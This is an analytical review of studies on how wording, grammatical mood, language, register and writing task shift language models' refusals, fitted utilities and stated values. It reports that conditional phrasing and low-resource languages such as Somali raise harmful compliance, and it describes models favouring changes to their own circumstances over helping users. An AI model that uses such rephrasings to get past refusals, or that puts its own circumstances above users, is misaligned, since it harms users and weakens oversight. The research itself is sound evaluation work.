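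The 36-point rise is larger than the gap between BanglaSafe's formal and casual prompts, but "refusal" no longer means quite the same thing. Refusing to write a misleading methods section leaves the user without the text, whereas a user who asks whether the omission is acceptable gets a complete and helpful answer from "No, it would mislead readers." The judge would count that answer as a refusal too, because it classified replies by whether they refused or gave meaningful help with misconduct.

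The rewritten test therefore mostly measures whether models recognise misconduct. In a separate experiment, Meguimtsop and Acuna asked the same eight models directly whether fulfilling each request would involve misconduct. The models said yes for 92% of the misconduct requests, close to the 88% refusal rate for the rewritten questions. For the most covert requests, the models recognised 91% as misconduct but refused only 33% when asked to do the work.

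Other rewrites kept the instruction but changed the information given with it. Stating the facts that the text would hide raised refusals from 49% to 65%, and stating the user's personal motive raised them from 55% to 63%. These smaller effects are better evidence about refusal itself, because the user is still asking for the same kind of help. Another experiment also provides better evidence, because the researchers did not change the requests. They added a system prompt, a standing instruction to the model, telling it to assess each request before responding. Refusals of misconduct requests rose from 58% to 87%, and refusals of legitimate requests rose from 2% to 6%.

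### When questions are refused less

An experiment on grammatical form seems at first to contradict the misconduct result. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite 100 harmful English requests from the imperative into seven other forms, including present, past and future questions, a conditional, and a statement. They tested 16 open models and counted a request as successful if any of ten replies was harmful. The conditional had the highest success rate on every model, 15 to 71 percentage points above the imperative.

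The two results are consistent because the studies used different kinds of questions. The questions used by Klerings and colleagues are still requests for the harmful information, like the last of the three sentences above, whereas Meguimtsop and Acuna's rewritten questions are requests for a judgment. Rephrasing a prompt as a question can therefore raise or lower refusal, depending on what the question requests.

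The size of the effect depends on the number of tries. For Gemma 2 2B, the gap between the imperative and the worst form was 60 points with ten tries but 24 points with one. Phrasing requests as statements hardly weakened this model's refusals. It complied with 2 of 100 harmful requests phrased as statements, compared with 24 phrased in the conditional. Klerings and colleagues suggest that statements and commands may both make the harmful intent more explicit.

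They traced part of the problem to training data. In the English prompts used to post-train three families of open models, between 59% and 87% of final sentences were imperatives, depending on the dataset. To test whether this matters, they trained a Llama base model with different sets of safety examples. When all the safety examples were imperatives, the model's unsafe-response rate over ten tries was 0% for imperative requests and 85% for conditional ones. When they varied the grammar of the examples, the conditional rate fell to 8%, but the imperative rate rose to 23%. The experiment covered only one model and a tenth of the original training mix, but it shows that training can make refusal depend on grammatical form.

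### Commands, statements and politeness

Developers also choose between commands and statements when they write system prompts. Mason (2026), in *Imperative Interference*, translated the system prompt of the coding assistant Claude Code into Mandarin, French and Spanish and measured how well four models followed its instructions. The experiments didn't test refusal, but they bear on the same question of whether a command works equally well in every language.

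Mason rewrote one block of instructions as a list of facts, such as "Disabled" and "Required". The variance in compliance between languages fell by 81%. In Mandarin, Claude Haiku 4.5 had always ignored the original block but always followed the rewritten one. In another experiment with the same model, removing instructions reduced compliance with the English prompt but had almost no average effect in Spanish. After Mason turned three Spanish commands into statements, removing instructions reduced compliance in Spanish too.

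He attributes these results to commands having different social force in different languages. The evidence for that explanation is thin. Each test had three trials, native speakers did not check the machine translations, and the list changed the layout as well as the grammar. In one of his analyses, the "declarative" category includes commands of the form "Do X". The experiment shows that rewriting can make an instruction more consistent across languages, at least for one model and one instruction, but it does not show that grammatical mood is the reason.

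Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner (2026), in *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue*, analysed 30 conversations in which people followed recipes with help from what seemed to be an automated assistant. Full commands were rare. Sixteen people mostly typed fragments such as "next", and others hinted ("I'm ready to start"), asked questions or added "please". A safety test written in imperatives may therefore use a form that is common in training data but uncommon in this kind of conversation.

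Elsweiler and colleagues then simulated 18,000 cooking conversations with five styles of user and three open models. Users who asked engaged questions received replies up to 90% longer than users who typed terse requests, with up to 38% more pieces of information. Politeness does not explain all of this difference, because people who ask more questions are also asking for more. The experiment did not measure refusals. *Say It Differently* (2025) reports that harmful requests led to more unsafe replies when their wording expressed fear, compassion or curiosity than when it was hostile. Tone includes more than politeness, so a test that varies only "please" and "thank you" would miss much of it.

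### Translation and refusal since 2023

Early research on translation made much simpler comparisons. Islam and colleagues recount that in 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful prompts into low-resource languages, which have relatively little training text, and reported a 79% success rate against GPT-4. GPT-4 is now old, but the weakness is still common in smaller open models.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) measured refusals of harmful requests in 23 languages. The average refusal rate was 87.9% in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) found larger gaps with 100 prompts in English and Somali.

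| Refusals of harmful requests | English | Somali |
|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 8B | 83% | 5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96% | 25% |

Differences of 40 to 93 points are much larger than BanglaSafe's register gap, so a poor choice of register in the translation is unlikely to explain them. "Non-English" is also too broad a category. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe replies to at most 18.4% of prompts in any Bengali condition in BanglaSafe, yet it refused only 7 of the 100 Somali requests.

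A model that fails to refuse does not always give a harmful answer. If it knows little Somali, for example, its reply may be useless. But poor comprehension does not fully explain the missing refusals. *Low-Resource Safety Failures* found that probes could usually separate harmful from harmless requests, even in languages where the model seldom refused. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a similar result for one multilingual model, in which harm detection was shared across English and several Indian languages but refusal was uneven.

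Results for larger and newer models are more mixed. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) gave ten models access to a tool and sent them harmful requests in seven languages. Qwen 3.5 27B gave no harmful replies in any language when it answered without calling the tool. Gemma 4 31B answered harmful requests directly between 1.7% and 24.5% of the time, most often in Igbo. Qwen produced harmful answers after using the tool, which a test of direct replies alone would have missed.

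Language makes little difference to refusals when the request is plainly harmless. In *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical questions in nine languages, GPT-4o refused 0.44% of questions overall, with the highest rates in Zulu (2.0%) and Swahili (1.5%). GPT-5.4 refused 0.06%, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

Some apparent refusals by commercial models are blocks by the provider's filters, which may act before or after the model replies. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes these blocks from refusals written by the model. On one set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, a filter blocked 17.4% of requests to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. A difference in refusal rates between languages or registers could therefore come from the filter, even if the model treats every version of a prompt alike.

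## Preferences elicited inside different writing tasks

Refusals change a good deal with format, but preferences at first seemed more stable. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes and concluded that the larger models have coherent values, which persist under translation and rewording. Trhlik and colleagues then put similar choices inside ordinary writing tasks and found that the broad order of preferences stayed the same but many of the details changed.

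### How choices become utilities

Mazeika and colleagues assembled 500 short outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They required the models to choose between two outcomes labeled "A" and "B", usually asking each question ten times and in both orders. A model that answers "A" in both orders therefore picks each outcome half the time, and the researchers count it as indifferent.

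They turned these percentages into utilities, numbers for how strongly the model favours each outcome, with a Thurstonian model. It assumes that the utility of an outcome varies from one choice to the next around a mean μ, with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a gap of 0 to 50%, a gap of 0.5 to 69% and a gap of 1 to 84%. As an invented example, suppose every outcome has a variance of 0.5, which makes the denominator 1. A model picks saving 100 dogs over receiving $10,000 in 69% of trials, and $10,000 over a kayak in 84%. The dogs are then 0.5 above the money and the money is 1 above the kayak, a total gap of 1.5, so the model should pick the dogs over the kayak in 93% of trials. If it does, one set of utilities fits all three choices. If it usually picks the kayak,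 its preferences form a cycle, which no set of utilities can fit.

In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of options formed a cycle, in which the model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. When these models answered in their own words, they named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the utility fitting on seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini. The utilities correctly predicted 94% of choices left out of the fit, although the paper reports a gap between such utilities and the models' behaviour.

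Mazeika and colleagues also calculated exchange rates. They offered different quantities of the same good, such as lives in one country, and fitted a curve to the utilities:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

The method models the utility of N lives in a country as a ln(N) + b. If a is 1 for two countries, and b is 0 for the first and 0.7 for the second, one life in the second has the same utility as about two in the first, because ln(2) is about 0.7. If the second country's b rises to 1.4, one life there matches about four in the first. Small changes in utility can therefore produce large changes in exchange rates. By this method, GPT-4o valued one life in Japan roughly as much as ten in the United States, though the researchers note that the same model may deny favouring any country when asked directly.

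*Utility Engineering* tested whether format mattered by translating the questions, adding typing errors, rephrasing the request, relabelling the options and placing the question after long software logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini correlated strongly across all these versions. The software logs were unrelated to the choice, so the test did not show how the models choose when the choice is part of a larger task.

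### The same choice in a news article or a vlog

Trhlik and colleagues tested a model's preferences in four writing tasks: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a vlog (video diary) script. Each prompt opened with a line such as "You are writing a reddit post", gave two options, and ended by telling the model to reason within that task and choose. The model could write up to 768 tokens (words or pieces of words) before naming its choice. A fifth version asked for the same choice without a writing task. None of the prompts told the model to play a character.

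The five models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Together they made more than 1.2 million choices, about half between countries and half between outcomes like those in *Utility Engineering*.

Trhlik and colleagues used their country questions to revisit an audit by Kerche, Zook and Graham, who found that GPT-4o-mini favoured the Global North and who treated this bias as a built-in feature of generative AI. The new study used 15 countries and six questions. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has "better vibes" or "cooler people", and two, about democracy and life expectancy, had measurable answers.

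For each model and question, they compared the choices in every pair of contexts. The choices differed significantly in 37% of these 300 comparisons (40% for questions of taste and 31% for questions with measurable answers). They then used Llama 3.3 70B to check whether smaller changes would have the same effect, paraphrasing the prompts and separately varying the temperature, which controls how random the output is.

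| What changed (Llama 3.3 70B) | Comparisons with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Writing task | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| Wording of the prompt | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |

Chance alone would make about 5% of the comparisons significant, so temperature had no detectable effect and paraphrasing had little. The test adds up shifts over all pairs of countries, so it can miss real changes when shifts in opposite directions cancel out. A second test, based on each country's rank, gave a similar contrast, with 36% of comparisons significant for writing tasks and 9% for wording.

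*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) similarly found that models gave different advice when the same odds were presented as losses instead of gains, with an average difference of 0.363 on the paper's risk measure. Rewriting the fixed templates as ordinary conversation did not change this difference. A preference can therefore stay the same across paraphrases and still depend on how the question frames the choice.

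The number of significant results does not measure how far the rankings moved. On questions of taste, Llama 3.3 70B moved a country by about one place out of 15 on average between contexts, and by six at most. The effect is easier to see in the gap between the average ranks of Southern and Northern countries. A gap of 7.5 would mean that every Northern country ranked above every Southern one.

| North–South gap on questions of taste (Llama 3.3 70B) | Plain question | News | Reddit | School | Vlog |
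|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 2.68 | 2.61 | 2.21 | 2.21 | 0.67 |
| Paraphrased | 2.41 | 2.75 | 2.21 | 2.21 | 1.00 |

Most of this model's preference for the North disappears in the vlog script, and paraphrasing does not restore it. On the questions about democracy and life expectancy, the gap was 7.5 in all five contexts. On taste, every model leaned further South than its own average in the vlog script and further North when it answered the plain question. Random variation would be unlikely to produce the same pattern in models from three countries.

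### Why the utilities look both stable and unstable

In the second half of the experiment, Trhlik and colleagues used 50 outcomes about human lives, money, animals, AI, the model itself and world events, and fitted separate utilities for each context. The average correlation between rankings from two contexts was 0.96, but in the average model, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

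Both figures can be true because a rank correlation over a long list mostly reflects large differences. The formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of outcomes and d is how many places each one moves. If all 50 outcomes moved five places, ρ would still be 0.94, and in the experiment they moved 2.5 places on average. Nuclear war stays near the bottom of the list whatever the model is writing, while outcomes of similar value change places. Mazeika and colleagues also correlated whole lists of utilities in their robustness checks, so those checks could have missed the same kind of reshuffling. The 60.8% figure exaggerates in the other direction, because each outcome has ten pairs of contexts in which it could change. Of the individual comparisons, 21.9% were significant.

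The claim that a model prefers saving a life to receiving money is therefore reliable in all five contexts. Finer claims are less reliable. Among the 14 outcomes about human lives in different regions, the correlation between the two least similar contexts was only 0.42 for Qwen3 30B and 0.59 for Llama 3.3 70B, though it was 0.96 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude's preferences were unstable on other outcomes. When writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from copying and modifying itself above averting one death for six of the seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a vlog script, and for none in the other three contexts.

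The figures reported by Trhlik and colleagues only partly support their claim that the instability is concentrated in human life and self-preservation, the subjects on which earlier researchers based their strongest safety conclusions. Significant rank changes were most common for animal welfare (34%), followed by human life (24%), self-preservation (22%), money (20%), AI (19%) and world events (7%). Self-preservation had only four outcomes, and three of the five models ranked them in the same order in every context.

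The exchange rates varied more than the ranks. Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero and divided one outcome's utility by another's, instead of using the logarithmic curve from *Utility Engineering*. If two outcomes have utilities of 2 and 1, the rate is 2. If the second utility falls to 0.8 in another context, the rate rises to 2.5. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate in the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. For money and a human life, the highest rate was 1.89 times the lowest.

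This method can inflate the variation. A ratio becomes very large when the outcome in its denominator is valued about the same as "no change", which helps explain why the most extreme 5% of pairs varied more than 38-fold in the average model. The zero point can also move, which alters every ratio. For example, Mistral's preferences were strongly against "no change" when it was writing a Reddit post. Finally, the highest of five noisy estimates will exceed the lowest even if the writing task has no effect. The paraphrase and temperature controls covered only the country questions, so it is unclear how much of the 2.47 is noise.

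In a smaller experiment, Trhlik and colleagues had Qwen3 30B choose between the outcomes without writing anything first, which is closer to the original method. The median variation fell from 2.33-fold to 1.36-fold. This suggests that the exchange rates in *Utility Engineering* would shift between contexts, but probably by less than the headline figure if the model gives only one-word answers.

Rankings can also be unstable because the items being ranked hardly differ. In another part of the study, nine models wrote freely on 100 topics, and classifiers scored the texts for emotions and personality traits. The order of the models changed with the type of text, but the median score differed from that of a reference text by only 0.3 percentage points. The utility results are more informative because the outcomes differ widely in value.

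### The plain question is also a context

All five models leaned further North on the plain question than on average across the five contexts. Llama 3.3 70B had a gap of 2.68 on the plain question, compared with a mean of 2.08, so an audit that used only that question would measure a stronger bias than most of the writing tasks produce. In the utility experiment, the plain question gave the second most unusual rankings, after the Reddit post. These results are a reason not to treat the plain question as a measure of what a model prefers before a writing task interferes.

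This may be because the models in effect chose to write a cautious, formal essay when nobody specified a kind of text. The vocabulary in their reasoning was close to that of the news articles, and they used more hedging words, such as "perhaps" and "seems", than in any other context. They usually reached a verdict in the last third of the text, whereas in news articles they did so around the middle.

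The plain question has its own register, so removing the writing task does not remove the influence of format. It is still a reasonable test of how a model answers plain questions, and its results are not always outliers. For countries, they were close to the results for news articles.

### Is the model predicting an author?

Trhlik and colleagues leave open the possibility that the model's preferences stay the same and it is only writing what a typical Reddit user or vlogger would choose. They argue that their conclusion holds either way, because the expressed preferences still depend on context.

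Some of the results fit this explanation well. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote Reddit posts, it ranked both owing money and a US housing market crash higher than it did elsewhere. An assistant has no obvious reason to want either, but a Reddit user could plausibly argue for a crash. The vlog script also requires the model to speak as the presenter, so "You receive $1,000,000" may refer to the presenter there, while in the plain question "you" is the model. If so, the writing task has changed the question's meaning as well as its format.

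Mazeika and colleagues show that their method can measure the preferences of an imagined speaker. They opened the prompt with "You are Joe Biden", or the same sentence with another politician's name, and fitted utilities as before. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump at 0.13. A forced choice can therefore yield orderly preferences that belong to a character, so their orderliness does not show whose preferences they are.

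The effect persists when the model has to answer at once, without reasoning. This rules out the version of the explanation in which the model writes a Reddit post and then merely sticks to what the post argued. With Llama 3.3 70B, the number of significant country comparisons rose from 22 to 41 out of 60 when reasoning was removed. The shifts were smaller, with the North–South gap between the plain question and the vlog script falling from 2.0 places to 1.0, but the answers were more consistent, so small shifts were easier to detect. One line about the writing task is enough to change the choice, and writing the text makes the change larger. The broader explanation, that the model predicts an author's choice, remains possible because a model could do that without writing anything.

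A direct test would be to ask the model, outside any writing task, what a typical Reddit user or vlogger would choose. If those predictions matched its choices inside the tasks, author prediction would be the simplest explanation. A second test could be to have the model give its own view in one Reddit post and write another for a user to publish. The cause matters to someone who wants to infer from these choices how the model would act on its own behalf, but it makes little difference to a newspaper that wants to know which country its AI-written articles will favour.

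### Who asks, and how

Developers find similar effects in their own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners, includes two tests of preferences under different framings.

In one experiment, Anthropic had the model choose which of two tasks it would rather do, from a set of 3,600, and converted the choices into Elo ratings, like those used for chess players. It then varied the question, for example by wording it casually, saying that other AI agents would do the leftover tasks, or asking which task seemed most enjoyable. Correlations between the ratings under these framings ranged from 0.73 to 0.89. When the question was which task seemed most helpful, the correlation with the model's ordinary preferences was only 0.48. This is reassuring about the method, because judging which task is most helpful is different from choosing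 which one to do, and should produce a different ranking.

In the second test, the model chose between a change it had suggested to its own circumstances, such as having input into its training, and giving a user minor help, such as saving them a few hours. The table shows how often three models chose the change to their own circumstances.

| Framing | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
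|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 59% | 47% | 40% |
| The question comes from Anthropic's model welfare team | 83% | 80% | 45% |
| A note says training may make models undervalue their own welfare | 91% | 90% | 57% |

The card reports the last two figures for Mythos Preview inconsistently, giving 83% for the welfare team in one place and 91% in another. The table's order matches the first statement and the pattern in the other two models.

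Anthropic points out that the models rank in the same order in every framing, which makes this a level shift. But the gaps between them vary. Opus 4.6 is 7 points above Sonnet 4.6 when the question is plain and 35 points above it when the welfare team asks. An evaluator who used only the plain question would conclude that the two models are nearly alike.

Rewording had much less effect than who was asking. When Anthropic put each choice to Mythos Preview 30 times in different words and orders, its answer differed from its majority answer only 8% of the time. But mentioning the welfare team adds information as well as changing the framing. The model learns that the people asking may be able to act on its answer, and it may also infer which answer they hope for. The note about training also gives the model a reason to choose its own welfare. A higher percentage could therefore reflect a preference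 that the model expresses only when it might make a difference, or a readiness to agree with the person asking.

The preference also depends on what the model has to give up. When it could instead avoid a minor harm, such as a user receiving an insult, Mythos Preview chose the change for itself only 12% of the time, even when the welfare team was asking. Later models may differ. According to *fable and mythos model welfare*, a commentary on Anthropic's later tests, Mythos 5 was more willing than other recent models to put helping the user above its own circumstances.

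## Stated values across languages and question types

A writing task can change which outcomes a model prefers. Since at least 2023, researchers have also tested whether translating a value question changes the answer. That year, *Assessing Cross-Cultural Alignment between ChatGPT and Human Societies* compared English prompts with prompts in other countries' main languages on a survey of cultural values. Two larger studies from 2026 appear to disagree about how much the language matters.

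### How far the answers move

For *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) wrote 18 dilemmas in Korean that set one value against another, such as candour against care, and translated them into English. Eight models answered each dilemma 40 times in each language, with the labels A and B swapped half the time. The share of answers favouring a given option differed between the languages by about 20 percentage points per dilemma, with averages for single models ranging from 15 to 26. Each model's majority choice changed with the language on two to six dilemmas. Chance explains less than half of the 20-point difference, because two sets of 40 answers would differ by at most 9 points on average if the language had no effect.

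*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller shifts between English and Russian. Its test has 224 short scenarios, each ending in a choice between two defensible actions. Half contrast religious with secular values, and half contrast obedience with personal freedom. A model's score on each scale is the share of its choices that favor secular values or personal freedom. For the eleven models tested in both languages, scores differed by an average of 3.6 points on the first scale and 2.9 on the second.

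These figures are not directly comparable. Won and colleagues averaged the size of the change on each dilemma, regardless of direction. Didenko and colleagues averaged each model's choices first and then compared the languages, so changes in opposite directions cancel. A model that moved 20 points one way on half the questions and 20 points the other way on the rest would have a shift of 20 points by the first method and zero by the second. GYROval therefore shows that the models' average choices changed little in Russian, but their choices on individual vignettes may have changed more.

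Whether the Russian shifts are statistically significant depends on what counts as an observation. Each model answered every vignette at least 30 times, but with randomness turned off, so the repeats were nearly identical. If every answer counts separately, 11 of the 22 shifts (eleven models on two scales) are significant after correction for multiple tests, but none are if each vignette counts once. Counting each vignette once is the sound method because repeated answers to the same vignette are not independent observations.

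However, Didenko and colleagues cite an estimate that reliably detecting a 3-point shift takes about 1,000 questions, and each scale has 112. The result is compatible with a small real effect, and ten of the eleven models moved towards freedom in Russian. But all eleven received the same translation, so a few loosely translated vignettes could have produced that agreement.

Both papers report that the models kept their order across languages, which would make the effect of language a level shift. In GYROval, the rank correlation between English and Russian was 0.90 on the obedience scale and 0.79 on the religious one. Won and colleagues measure how decided a model is, on an index from 0 (an even split on every dilemma) to 1 (the same choice every time), and their claim is mainly that Claude Opus 4.8 is less decided than Claude Haiku 4.5 in both Korean and English. Other models changed places.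 GPT-5.4 went from seventh of eight in Korean to second in English, and Gemini 2.5 Flash went from fourth to last. Across all eight models, the rank correlation is only about 0.30, although many of the scores are close together.

The index also depends on how the evaluator accesses the model. Through Anthropic's subscription client, Opus 4.8 gave the same letter in both orders on 11 of the 18 dilemmas and scored 0.34. Through the programming interface with reasoning turned on, it did so on four and scored 0.64. Won and colleagues used the same access route when they compared languages, but a model that looks more decided in English may just repeat the same letter in both orders less often in that language.

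### Single questions and scenarios

In an earlier study, published in 2025, Didenko and other colleagues asked six models short, one-off questions about cultural values in five languages. Language had a large effect, and a model's answers often varied more between languages than different models' answers did within one language. Didenko and colleagues now think the main reason was the format, because the earlier questions asked for an attitude, while the vignettes describe a situation.

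This explanation is plausible because a bare question about deferring to authority leaves the model to supply the authority, the setting and the stakes, and the language may influence what it supplies. A vignette about a nurse who disagrees with a surgeon specifies most of those details. But the two studies also used different models, languages and theories of values, so comparing them cannot establish that the format caused the difference. Testing this would take an experiment in which the same models answer both kinds of question in the same languages.

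A single question can give unstable results. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) asked models whether to accept money on a user's behalf in return for a 60-minute wait, and estimated the amount at which each model would accept half the time. The table shows four of the six models, all of them now old.

| Price of a 60-minute wait | English | French | Dutch | Chinese |
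|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €0.37 | €0.52 | €0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €6.14 | €1.72 | over €1,000 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €3.95 | €2.59 | €4.26 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €7.40 | €10.88 | €4.76 |

Llama had the second-lowest price of the four in English but by far the highest in Chinese. Rewording the English question so that the user asked for help in the first person lowered GPT-4o's price from €5.32 to €2.49.

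In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) measured this sensitivity to wording for a questionnaire and scenarios. Ten models completed the Portrait Values Questionnaire, in which respondents rate how similar they are to 40 short descriptions of people. The models also answered 15,000 scenario questions based on Reddit posts, choosing among four actions in each. Each test had five versions of its instructions. Across the versions, the standard deviation of a model's score for a value was on average 9.3% of the mean for the questionnaire and 2.5% for the scenarios.

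Scenarios look much steadier on these figures, but part of the difference probably comes from test length. The questionnaire has about four items for each of its ten values, while actions representing each value appear about 6,000 times in the scenarios. In any format, an average over thousands of answers is usually steadier than an average over a few.

Scores on scenarios also depend on things other than wording. In GYROval, the average score was 57% when the model acted as someone's agent and 80% when it judged another person's behaviour. This gap was much larger than any shift between English and Russian, but some of it may come from the vignettes' content, which differs between roles.

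Didenko and colleagues also kept the two options in a fixed order. Where they could identify the secular or freer option from its wording, it came second 91.5% of the time. A model that tends to pick the second option would do so in both languages, making its values look more stable than they are.

### Language or country

Someone who writes in Hindi is probably from India, so a model may respond to the language itself or to what it implies about the user. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) separated these effects by adding a sentence such as "I am from India" to some prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave advice on ten personal dilemmas, including an arranged marriage and the care of ageing parents, for users from ten countries. Two model judges rated the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

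| Average rating of the advice | No country stated | Country stated |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt in English | 4.23 | 3.71 |
| Prompt in the local language (English for Nigeria) | 3.94 | 3.74 |

Stating the country lowered the average by about half a point in English. Once the country was stated, the language made almost no difference to the average, because the models moved in different directions. Claude's advice was 0.14 points more collectivist in the local language than in English, and Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4's was 0.09 points more individualist, a shift Jeripity Venkata treats as no effect. The shifts for Claude and Gemini are significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.017 and 0.034), but neither is significant after correcting for testing three models, though Claude's is very close.

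Jeripity Venkata notes that formal register could instead explain the language effects. Formal Hindi is more deferential than casual English, so a model might respond to it with more deferential advice, regardless of any assumptions about Indian culture. Jeripity Venkata answers that stating the country changes the advice even when the prompt stays in English. The country label therefore has its own effect, but that doesn't explain why prompts in the local language and in English still get different advice when the label is the same.

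Claude and Gemini shifted in opposite directions on the same translations, so a deferential tone could explain both shifts only if it affects the two models differently. Formal Bengali did affect some models' refusals of harmful requests more than others'. Testing formal and casual versions of each dilemma in both Hindi and English would help separate the effect of register from that of language.

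The judges are another possible cause, because they may rate the same advice differently in Hindi and in English. They also knew which country the user came from, but this seems to have had little effect on their ratings. When no country was stated in the prompts, the Nigerian and American versions were identical English texts, and the advice received average ratings of 4.17 and 4.23.

*LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) also found that naming a country has more effect than changing the language. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté gave ten models 63 survey questions in 11 languages, with and without an instruction to answer from a particular cultural perspective. Both the language and the instruction changed the answers, but the instruction did more to bring them closer to those of people in the country concerned. Combining the instruction with the local language worked no better than giving it in English.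 Even with the instruction, the models' answers stayed closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Telling a model to speak for a country is a stronger cue than telling it where the user is from, so the two studies do not measure quite the same effect.

*Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?*, an informal test from 2026, varied the language without naming a country. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini were asked to rate sensitive topics from 0 to 100 for "how important and positive they are for society", 20 times in each of four languages. In Arabic, the models generally gave lower ratings to homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion, and higher ratings to Islam, Christianity and religion in general. Ratings of democracy, free speech and gender equality were more stable. Sonnet 4.6 rated almost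 everything between about 60 and 70, except in Hindi, where it refused all 20 times.

The author warns that the test covers few topics and languages, that translation may alter the meaning, and that a single number is a crude summary of a judgement. The question also asks about two things at once, since a person can think religion is important without thinking it is positive. Twenty answers to one translation do not show whether another translation would give the same result. Sonnet's narrow range could reflect even-handedness or a habit of using one part of the scale. Because Sonnet refused to answer in Hindi, it has no Hindi ratings to compare.

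### When a translation changes the question

All these comparisons assume that a translated question means the same as the original, but words in two languages rarely match exactly. The French word "conscience", for example, can mean either "conscience" or "consciousness". Jeripity Venkata, who used Google Translate, notes that "family obligation" has connotations in Hindi that a direct translation may not preserve.

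Grammar can also add information in translation. The English "you" doesn't indicate the relationship between the speakers, but a French translator has to choose between the familiar "tu" and the polite "vous". That choice also sets the register, so an experiment that seems to vary only the language varies the register too.

One language version can also lack content that the other has. The Russian vignettes in GYROval have on average 89% as many words as the English ones, but one has only 31% as many as its English counterpart, so it may lack part of its scenario. The team confirmed that the item numbers matched across the two versions, but this does not show that the texts mean the same thing.

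Back-translation is a common check. A second translator, who has not seen the original, puts the translation back into the first language, and the researchers compare the two texts. If "duty" comes back as "debt", they know something has gone wrong. The method catches lost or altered content but misses any change that the second translation undoes. "Tu" and "vous" both come back as "you", so a change of register doesn't show up, and a clumsy word-for-word translation can produce a perfect back-translation. Native speakers who edit the translation, as they did for Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, are more likely to notice these problems.

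With native authorship, speakers of each language write their own questions about the same value. The questions sound natural and can use local situations. But because the questions differ, a difference in scores between languages may come from their content. Comparing how the models rank within each language is safer.

Won and colleagues wrote their dilemmas in Korean and translated them into English, whereas GYROval and the audit by Jeripity Venkata started from English. Researchers could write half of the questions in each language and translate each half into the other. They could then estimate the effects of language and translation separately.

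### Stated values, choices and advice

Even within one language, a model's stated values may not match its choices. Huang and colleagues compared the priority that models gave to ten values on the questionnaire with the priority implied by their choices in the scenarios. The correlation was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for 47 American participants. Didenko and colleagues cite a weaker result from a study called STONIC, in which the median rank correlation between the same questionnaire and free-text responses to situations was 0.04 across 14 models.

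Huang and colleagues call this a gap between knowledge and action, but the scenario choices may reflect which actions were better advice rather than which values the models hold. Every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or higher on these choices, and the models' average correlated at 0.99 with the human average, although individual people differed widely. Language models wrote each action to express a particular value, and an action that expresses pleasure-seeking will often be poor advice for someone in debt. If the choices mainly reflect the quality of the advice, they will correlate weakly with the questionnaire even for a model that acts on its values.

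Written advice is closer to what users receive. Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2024) found in *How Well Do LLMs Represent Values Across Cultures?* that models could tell the values of different cultures apart but often failed to uphold them when giving advice.

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) compared each model's advice with the values it had endorsed for the same dilemma. The model first stated whether the advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of ten values. It then wrote the advice, and a model judge labelled the values in it. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and random labels score about 0.30, four models scored between 0.44 and 0.48. When the models had to reason step by step before giving advice, agreement fell for three of them and rose slightly for Gemini 3 Flash.

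These scores make the mismatch look larger than it is. The measure weights all three labels equally, so a few errors on a rare label can lower the score a lot. GPT-4o scored 0.45, but Rakshit and colleagues report an average distance between its two sets of labels that implies at least 66% of the labels matched. Some of those matches are easy, because many values have no bearing on a given dilemma. On the other hand, the measure counts a value as neutral if the advice never expresses it, even if the advice is consistent with it.

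A model's stated view can also depend on which side the question takes. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) asked models in separate prompts to explain why they believed each side of a controversy. A pair of answers scores 100 if both express the same view and 0 if they completely contradict each other. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 68 and GPT-4o averaged 25.

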